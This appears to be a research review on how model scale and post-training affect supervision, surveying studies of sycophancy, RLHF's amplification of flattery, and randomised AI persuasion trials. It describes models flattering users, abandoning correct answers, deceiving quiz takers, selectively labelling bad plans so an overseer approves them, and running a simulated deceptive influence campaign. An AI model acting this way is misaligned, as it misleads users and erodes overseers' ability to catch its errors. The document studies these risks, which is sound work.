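Supervision is easier when a model can fix the faults its overseer points out. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested this ability on a simple task, removing offensive words from a sentence in response to feedback. GPT-3 models with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters succeeded around 1% of the time, the 6.7-billion model 8.7%, and the 175-billion model 38.5%. The InstructGPT versions did about as well at each size (35.6% for the largest), so nearly all of the improvement came with size.

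In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers preferred a small InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3. The preference was stronger when the models were the same size. Labelers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also had a few worked examples to copy. These findings are compatible with the previous result, even though they seem to point the other way, because post-training gets a model to attempt what the user asked, which is most of what people notice in everyday requests. A small model may still be unable to carry out a precise correction.

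Size also affects whether post-training makes a model less capable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefits of modest alignment measures grew with model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the small models and raised that of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the two large models did about as well as before. A developer working only with small models would have concluded that making a model well behaved makes it less capable, and Bai, Jones and colleagues warn in a footnote against extrapolating this way.

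Attacks by people give a more direct test of behaviour. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, a practice called red teaming. They made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
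- a prompted model that wrote 16 answers, from which a reward model picked the least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The version that picked from 16 answers was the hardest to attack at every size, largely because it was evasive.

This looks like good evidence that size and RLHF together make a model easier to control, but some of the improvement may come from a better overseer. Each reward model was the same size as the model it trained, so the 52-billion-parameter assistant also had a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In that respect, the experiment is more like the case of an improving overseer than that of a fixed one.

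In the 2023 study of self-correction by Ganguli and colleagues, supervision got both easier and harder as models grew. In one test, models read, for example, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and had to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. Without further instructions, larger models relied on stereotypes more often. When the researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, the trend reversed, and models with about 22 billion parameters or more could correct themselves. At 175 billion parameters, adding both that instruction and a request to think about how to avoid bias cut the bias score by 84%.

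The largest model would have been the easiest to correct for an overseer who knew about the bias, but without correction it gave more biased answers than a small model. Instructions could also overcorrect the bias. In a test about admitting law students to a course, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white applicants over otherwise identical Black ones by 3 percentage points. When the researchers told it to disregard race and think first, it favoured Black applicants by 7 points.

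A model that follows its overseer's instructions more reliably will also follow bad ones more reliably. When Liu and colleagues told their models to give biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every task.

More recent evidence comes from a benchmark designed for another purpose. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in three kinds of five-round conversation. In the debate task, they told the model to defend an assigned side of an argument. The user then made the same objection four times, in the same words and without giving a reason. The task therefore tests instruction-following as well as sycophancy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 kept to its side for an average of 0.83 rounds with 7 billion parameters, 3.65 with 14 billion and 4.90 with 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter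 model changed sides 2.63 times per conversation, while the 72-billion-parameter model almost never did.

Newer models are not better at everything. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models to judge claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the much newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. In 92% of cases, GPT-5.2 answered that the matter depended on missing information, so for the most part it was hedging rather than being fooled. When Chang added a checker that rejected any answer that did not follow from the model's own reasoning, the model hedged less and judged better, which suggests that it had the necessary knowledge. Comparing two releases can't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a more capable model can be less useful to an overseer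 in a way that is easy to see.

### Echoing the user's opinions

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It is the best-studied behaviour that might get worse as models get larger. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first results on flattery by model size in 2022. They put a short biography of the user before an opinion question and checked whether the model gave the answer that person would like. Larger models did so more often. According to the account of this work in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models trained only to predict text already had this tendency, and RLHF neither added to it nor removed it.

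Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on Google's PaLM in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They used 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions, on subjects such as politics where no answer is objectively correct. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised the share of answers that matched the user's view by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion raised it by a further 10.0%. Training the models to follow instructions had a larger effect, raising the share by an average of 26.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers called the trend with size striking because they saw no immediately clear reason for it.

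In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist got a different result from OpenAI's base models, which have had no post-training. These models showed little or no sycophancy on one of Perez's tests, about opinions on language-processing research. Only later models with instruction training clearly agreed with the user. So base models from three companies gave conflicting results on similar questions, and size alone can't explain the difference.

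Larger PaLM models may agree with users more simply because they are better at predicting text. If a document introduces a person as a committed liberal, a liberal answer is a good prediction of what comes next, and a larger model is more likely to make it. This would explain the extra agreement without assuming that the model is trying to please the user, but it doesn't explain the results from OpenAI's models.

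### Giving up a correct answer

Questions of fact allow a clearer test of sycophancy, because a model that can answer correctly may still give a wrong answer to agree with the user. Most of the newer studies use such questions, and most find less sycophancy in larger models.

In another task, Hong and colleagues asked questions that rested on a false assumption and then had the user insist on it. Qwen2.5 held out for 1.93 rounds with 7 billion parameters, 2.31 with 14 billion and 2.35 with 72 billion. In a third task, where the user kept defending a stereotype, the same three sizes held out for 0.72, 1.14 and 1.32 rounds. These improvements are much smaller than those in the debate. Models trained to reason at length did better than their ordinary counterparts on all three tasks. On the stereotype task, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 held out for 2.72 rounds and DeepSeek-V3 for 1.99.

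Some of the responses counted as sycophantic in the false-assumption task reflect ignorance. When models had failed to object to a false assumption, the researchers asked them directly whether it was true. Depending on the model, they identified it as false in 51% to 75% of these cases, and in the rest they had no correct answer to abandon.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that post-training makes sycophancy worse. For the debate task, they calculated how often models that started on their assigned side stayed on it after the first objection.

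| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 93.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 97.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 100% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89.1% | 100% |

Post-training badly damaged the two smallest models but did almost no damage to the three largest, so the conclusion holds mainly for small models. The comparison also makes base models look better than they are, because they tend to repeat the same text in every later round and so keep their position whatever the user does.

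De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the combination of size and post-training more thoroughly. They tested 56 models from six families, with between 0.3 billion and 32 billion parameters, on questions with one true and one false option. Each model faced only questions that it answered correctly without social pressure. The researchers then added a sentence of pressure. Models switched to the false option 55% of the time when an expert endorsed it and 17% of the time when a very unsure user suggested it. Sentences that gave the user's status but favoured no option had almost no effect.

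Their analysis separates two reasons why a model might keep the true answer under pressure. It may have strongly favoured that answer to begin with, or the pressure may have little effect on it. If a model favours the true answer by 2 units on a log-odds scale and the user's remark pushes it 3 units the other way, it switches. With an initial lead of 5 units, it would have kept the right answer despite the same push. A model that switches less often may therefore still be shifted just as far by the same remark.

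Larger post-trained models switched clearly less often than smaller ones, whether or not they had started out confident. In base models, the switching rate hardly changed with size. The typical lead still grew by 2.88 units from the smallest to the largest base model in a family, compared with 7.68 units for post-trained models. Larger base models were also slightly easier to push, which cancelled part of their gain, while larger post-trained models were slightly harder to push.

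The effect of post-training depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models that differed only in post-training, using whichever kind of pressure worked best on each. The post-trained model was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had similarly found that RLHF reduced the abilities of small models and improved those of large ones.

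A study by Yao and colleagues from October 2026 explains some of the remaining disagreement by examining when in training models become sycophantic. They tested 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from five lines of development, at every publicly available stage of training. They found two behaviours with separate origins.

One is deference to a claim that appears along with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training changed how strongly models reacted, but almost never how they ranked the sources.

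The other behaviour is abandoning an answer when the user challenges it. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they were most confident. Naming an alternative had a larger effect. "I think the answer is X" changed 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply.

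Perez and Wei measured agreement with a view stated in the question, which explains why they found it in base models. Hong measured resistance to objections, which depends more on post-training. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of size only briefly, using Qwen2.5 models up to 72 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. A claim in the question swayed larger models about as much as small ones, and larger base models were hardly firmer than smaller ones. De Marez and colleagues had found that base models' leads grew with size, but their smallest models had only 0.3 billion parameters, so the gain may come mostly among the smallest models.

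### A correlation of −0.96 among small vision models

The strongest correlation with size comes from a very different task. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) asked six models to rate how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters matched their descriptions. They called a rating sycophantic if it was high but the model's explanation mentioned few of the features in the description. The smallest model, with 450 million parameters, did this in 22.3% of cases. The other five, with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, did it in 6.0% to 12.0% of cases. The correlation between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

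With only six models, a single one can produce most of a correlation like this. Without the smallest model, the correlation weakens to about −0.71, which could easily be chance for five models. The two models with 7 billion parameters had rates of 10.5% and 6.0%, and size can't explain that difference. All six models came from different makers, so post-training varied along with size. The correlation with size was not statistically significant on the researchers' other measure, the average gap between a model's rating and the evidence it cited.

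The task also has no user whose opinion the model could agree with. Shah and colleagues measured something closer to careless grading. This matters for supervision because developers use models as graders, but the results can't be added to a curve of how often models flatter people.

### How RLHF can amplify flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In brief, this happens when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly.

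Consider a user who holds a false belief. Let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with the belief before RLHF, with the remaining 1 − p correcting it. In the idealised version of RLHF that the paper analyses, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β describes how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and m₀ the average for correcting ones, the share of agreeing answers changes by

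p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

The denominator is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 30 of every 100 answers agree. The reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0, and each point of reward doubles an answer's weight in training. The 30 agreeing answers then count as 60 against 70 corrections, so the share that agree rises from 30% to 46%. If training is twice as strong, each point quadruples the weight, and the share rises to 63%. If the reward model had scored correction at 1 and agreement at 0, with each point doubling the weight, the share would have fallen to 18%.

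The formula doesn't contain model size, but size could affect the starting point. The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. If only 2% of answers agree, doubling their weight raises the share to just 3.9%. This fits the finding that large post-trained models hold on to facts well, since they start out strongly favoring the true answer. That starting point offers less protection on questions of opinion, where the model has no fact to rely on. It also doesn't protect against very strong training. If agreeing answers had 64 times the weight, their share would rise from 2% to 57%.

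Shapira and colleagues also note that increasing the pressure may not keep moving sycophancy in the same direction. For example, a reward model might give a score of 1 to each of 100 answers that correct the user. Of 100 answers that agree with the user, it might score 99 at 0 and one very charming answer at 5, so corrections score much higher on average. If each point doubles an answer's weight, the corrections count for 200 and the agreeing answers for 99 + 32 = 131, so the agreeing share falls from 50% to 40%. With twice the pressure, each point quadruples the weight. The corrections then count for 400 and the agreeing answers for 99 + 1,024 = 1,123, so the agreeing share rises to 74%.

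In this example, sycophancy falls and then rises as training pressure increases. The curve has the shape the two-part claim requires, but the model's ability stays constant throughout. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under gentle training and then trained harder would unexpectedly see it rise. The example proves only that such a curve is possible.

To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and had publicly available reward models score them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made sycophancy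 rarer. The theory had correctly predicted the direction of change in both cases.

If reward models learn this bias from people, human ratings should show it as well. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for it in three large collections of human preferences and found that it was weak. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. RLHF could therefore increase or reduce sycophancy in the same model, depending on whose ratings the developer used.

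### One curve or different tests?

The results on size point in different directions.

| Study | Parameters | Source of pressure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Up to 52 billion | User's biography and views | More agreement |
| Wei and colleagues | 8–540 billion | User's stated opinion | More agreement |
| Hong and colleagues | 7–72 billion | Repeated objections | Less caving |
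| De Marez and colleagues, with post-training | 0.3–32 billion | Endorsement of a false answer | Less switching |
| De Marez and colleagues, base models | 0.3–32 billion | Endorsement of a false answer | Little change in switching |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.45–8 billion | None | Fewer unsupported high ratings |

Sycophancy rose in one model family and fell in another over much the same range of sizes. PaLM became more likely to repeat the user's opinion between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 became much less likely to give in to objections between 7 billion and 72 billion. The difference must come from the tests, the training or both. So although the falls appear mostly in small models and the rises extend to the largest, the results don't fit a single curve in which sycophancy declines up to some size and then increases.

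The tests differ in that more knowledge gives a model a basis for rejecting a false factual claim, but no comparable basis for disagreeing with someone's politics. This can't be the whole explanation, because results on factual questions conflict too. De Marez and colleagues cite one study in which larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily swayed by explanations for wrong answers, and another that found no clear relation to size across model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that trends with size depend on the setting, and lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounds. Running the PaLM opinion questions on the Qwen2.5 models would help settle the matter by changing the test while keeping the models the same.

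A trend within one test can also reverse beyond the largest model tried. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023, collected tasks on which larger models did worse, including some involving negation. Researchers at Google later tested still larger models, and performance recovered on several of the tasks, producing a U-shaped curve that extrapolation from the original results would have missed.

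In those U-shaped results, the models got worse and then better, which is the opposite of the pattern claimed for supervision. The same is true of the stereotype test, where bias rose with size and then fell when the researchers asked for fairness, and of post-training, which harmed small models and helped large ones. No family of models in these experiments became clearly less sycophantic and then clearly more so as it grew. But the warning against extrapolation also applies to declines in sycophancy, because most of the studies that found one stopped at 72 billion parameters or fewer and can't rule out a later rise.

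### Echoing a belief and changing one

Even a firm finding that larger models flatter users more would be weak evidence that supervision eventually gets harder because models shape what their evaluators believe. Sycophancy tests measure the user's influence on the model rather than the reverse. In most of them, the user is a fixed line of text, so there are no beliefs for the model to change.

Flattery and persuasion affect an overseer differently. Suppose an overseer judges 100 answers, has an opinion about each question beforehand, and is wrong about 20 of them. A model that always echoes the overseer will give 20 wrong answers, and the overseer will accept them all, so the undetected failure rate is 20%. More flattery can't raise that rate, because the model never contradicts a correct opinion. A persuasive model can raise it further. If it talks the overseer out of 10 correct opinions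 and leaves the 20 errors alone, the rate rises to 30%.

A low sycophancy score doesn't guarantee easy supervision either. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, criticises Hong's benchmark because the user never offers a valid reason to change position. A model that sensibly ignores empty objections therefore gets the same score as one that stubbornly ignores good arguments. Yao and colleagues similarly note that a firm model holds on to its wrong answers as well as its right ones when challenged. An overseer wants a model that changes its position only when given good reasons, but the experiments on size have mostly tested only whether models hold their position when given none. They also leave open whether RLHF makes human graders more likely to err, which can only be tested with real people.

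## Randomised trials of AI persuasion

In a persuasion trial, people state a belief, talk with a model that researchers have told to change it, and then state the belief again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about something neutral or have no conversation at all. Researchers need this control group because people's answers shift between the two measurements even when nobody tries to persuade them. If average agreement with a statement rises from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale after a persuasive conversation, and from 40 to 43 without one, the effect is 9 points.

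These trials are relevant to the claim that supervision eventually gets harder because models can shape what their evaluators believe. They support that claim only if more capable models are more persuasive and what persuades the public also persuades overseers.

### Scale helps, but post-training can help more

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. Its three experiments covered 707 political issues, which 76,977 British adults discussed with one of 19 models in conversations averaging nine minutes. The conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

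To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute raised persuasion by 1.83 percentage points. Across all models the gain was 1.59 points. Among models that kept their developers' own post-training it was 0.32 points, which is not reliably different from zero and is significantly smaller than the gain among the models with identical post-training. Post-training varied along with scale in that group, so that gain is weak evidence about the effect of scale alone.

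Other changes made a larger difference than a tenfold increase in compute.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

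The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model would have needed about 160 times the compute to improve as much through scale alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

The reward model in the table was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, it picked the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no reliable effect.

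A smaller study found the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added almost nothing. However, the researchers had first trained the baseline model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, so some of the gain may be recovery from that training.

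### Two studies that seem to disagree about size

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had concluded that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. In the study, 25,982 Americans gave their views on one of ten policy issues, most of them after reading a single message by one of 24 models or by a person. The researchers found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

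The two sets of results are similar when both are measured against compute. In the 2024 study, persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for ten times the parameters. Compute grows with both parameters and training data, so if the data grows in step with the model, ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. The gain is then about 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the later figure of 1.59. Returns diminish in both cases, since each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

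The studies differ on whether the gains will continue. In the 2024 study, the advantage of larger models disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. The best models already met these criteria perfectly, so the researchers expected a ceiling for single messages. In a conversation, a model can also answer objections and bring up new facts, which leaves more room for improvement.

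According to the 2024 explanation, larger models were more persuasive mostly because they did what the researchers asked. This also complicates the claim that supervision gets easier and then harder, because the improvement in following instructions that makes a model easier to supervise may make it more persuasive whenever someone asks it to persuade.

### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 trials, the most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every 22 seconds over nine minutes.

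Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% as accurate. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But the changes that most increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Across all prompts, its share was 12.5 points lower than the older GPT-4o's.

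False claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. A plausible explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. This is still a problem for an overseer, because the conversations with the most errors also leave the least time to check each claim.

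### Trials on models from 2025 and 2026

More recent trials compare models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among such workers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

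The online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. AI outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points, so its effect was about 13 points. Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

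Much of the AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, which left it exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters.

It is harder to say whether models have become more persuasive. In the 2025 trials, the newer GPT-4o had already moved people by 11.8 points, averaged over good and bad prompts. The 2026 trials used only the prompt that had worked best, and their issues and control groups also differed. So their 13-point result is not evidence of a jump in persuasiveness, although the 2026 models were far more capable than GPT-4o in most other ways.

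Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, attribute a substantial increase in persuasiveness to recent gains in capability. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, included 19,145 people. In the first, on immigration, models raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted less than a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, so the format may explain much of the difference.

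Persuasiveness in these experiments doesn't follow general capability very closely either. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude also came first and Grok last overall in the first experiment, which used mostly older models. This suggests that each company's training matters. The prompt to use facts, which was very effective in the 2025 trials, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but increased Claude's.

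There is also evidence for a closer link with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, in which a model's general capability correlated strongly with its success at persuading people. Weaker models often hardened the opinion they were meant to change. Across the trials, more capable models tend to be more persuasive, but the relationship is loose, and post-training can easily have a larger effect than a generation of progress.

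### When the listener is a model

Models increasingly serve as overseers, and researchers can test them far more cheaply than people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow of how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what to reveal.

Suppose a model submits ten plans, three of them sound, and the overseer can't tell which. The overseer approves a plan only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound, so it approves none. If the model marks all three sound plans and three of the seven bad ones as "ready", each marked plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and the overseer approves all six. The undetected failure rate rises from zero to 30%, even though the overseer knows exactly how the model chooses which plans to mark. If the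 overseer instead required a 75% chance, the model could mark only one bad plan alongside the three sound ones, and the rate would be 10%.

Cheng and You had seven models argue with the same listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 7. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had moved its rating by 0.23 points, GPT-4o by 0.62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.27. The researchers conclude that persuasiveness improves with size. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved the rating by 0.42 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 0.44, so the large differences are between models that also differ in training. Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 0.44.

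The effect also depended on the listener. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points but moved the Llama listener, which is about the same size, by only 0.23.

In a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) varied the sizes of both the persuader and the listener within the Qwen1.5 family. Models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters argued for or against propaganda statements, and Roy measured how much the listener's answers changed. The persuader's size made little difference, but the listener's size mattered a lot. The smallest listener changed its answers a little, the 7-billion-parameter one changed them most, and the 14-billion-parameter one hardly changed them at all. Roy suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model understood the arguments well enough to be affected by them but lacked stable views of its own.

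If this held generally, improving a weak overseer could make it easier to mislead before making it harder. This differs from the two-part claim in two ways, since the overseer's ability is what varies, and difficulty rises before it falls. The result is also fragile, because Roy's measure captures how much a listener's answers changed but not in which direction, so a listener that became more opposed would also count as persuaded. And when Roy included persuaders from other model families, the 14-billion-parameter model ranked fourth of nine for resistance, behind the 1.8-billion-parameter one, so its near-immunity may apply mainly to arguments from other Qwen models.

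Models from 2026 also differ in how they respond to persuasion. In the first of three experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had an estimated effect of 0.67 on Gemma 4-31B, 0.54 on GPT-5.4 Mini and roughly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the third experiment, its effect on Gemma was −0.30. A persuader that succeeds with one listener in one setting may therefore fail or backfire with a different listener or in a different setting, so it is risky to use a model as a stand-in for a human overseer.

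### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

That risk affected a safety test of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the strongest models of 2026. In September, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. The company has two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

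The model had tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and had to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks despite bans and rate limits. One scenario involved discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other involved inflaming social divisions. Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training, because the normal versions refuse such tasks. It ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level and reported the median score out of 32.

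| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the test's maximum, so the test could no longer separate models close to the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, and a simulation can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

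Both reasons are good grounds for doubting the test, but not for thinking the model falls short. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had judged Opus 5 to be well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The score also reflects much besides persuasion, such as replacing banned accounts. Changing beliefs without the target's awareness is the part of Tier 2 that matters most for supervision, and it is the part that requires human participants.

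### From voters to overseers

Most participants in these trials hold an opinion on a political question with no agreed answer, and nobody pays them to find mistakes. A quiz with correct answers comes closer to supervision. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for being right. Some chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

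| How often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | Claude | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Difference in percentage points | 42.9 | 49.8 |

The last row shows how well quiz takers told good advice from bad. A perfect judge would score 100, and one who accepted both equally often would score zero. Claude made people more willing to accept either kind of advice and worse at telling the two apart. The 45.7% is roughly a false positive rate, although some of those people would have chosen the wrong answer without persuasion.

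A more persuasive adviser won't necessarily cause more undetected failures, because it may also be wrong less often. On these figures, Claude would cause fewer than the human persuaders if it gave wrong advice at least 23% less often than they did. The undetected failure rate depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how often people accept its wrong advice. The researchers fixed the first at about half the time, so the trial measured only the second.

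Several differences between the quiz and real supervision suggest that overseers would do better than the quiz participants. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, but an overseer can usually look things up, run a program or ask a colleague. They also told Claude to deceive people, which developers don't normally do, although training on human ratings can teach a model to convince its graders without being told to. An overseer can also demand short answers, which should help because the 2026 trials found that length and speed gave AI much of its advantage. Short answers are less practical when the work is long, such as a large program.

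Other differences could make overseers easier to persuade than the participants in these trials. Quiz takers became less compliant with Claude over the ten questions, but they were getting bad advice about half the time and knew that their partner might not be helpful. An overseer whose model is wrong once in a hundred outputs has few chances to learn the same caution. People also come to a political discussion with opinions that make them harder to persuade, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar proof or piece of code may have no view. In the 2026 trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more).

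The persuasive gains from scale give little reason to expect that they alone would make supervision start to get harder. The average condition in the 2025 trials moved people by 9.4 points, so the 1.59 points added by a tenfold increase in compute are a rise of 17%. No trial has tested whether the share of failures that overseers miss grows in the same proportion. Even if it did, the rate of undetected failures would keep falling as long as each tenfold increase in compute removed more than about 15% of failures.

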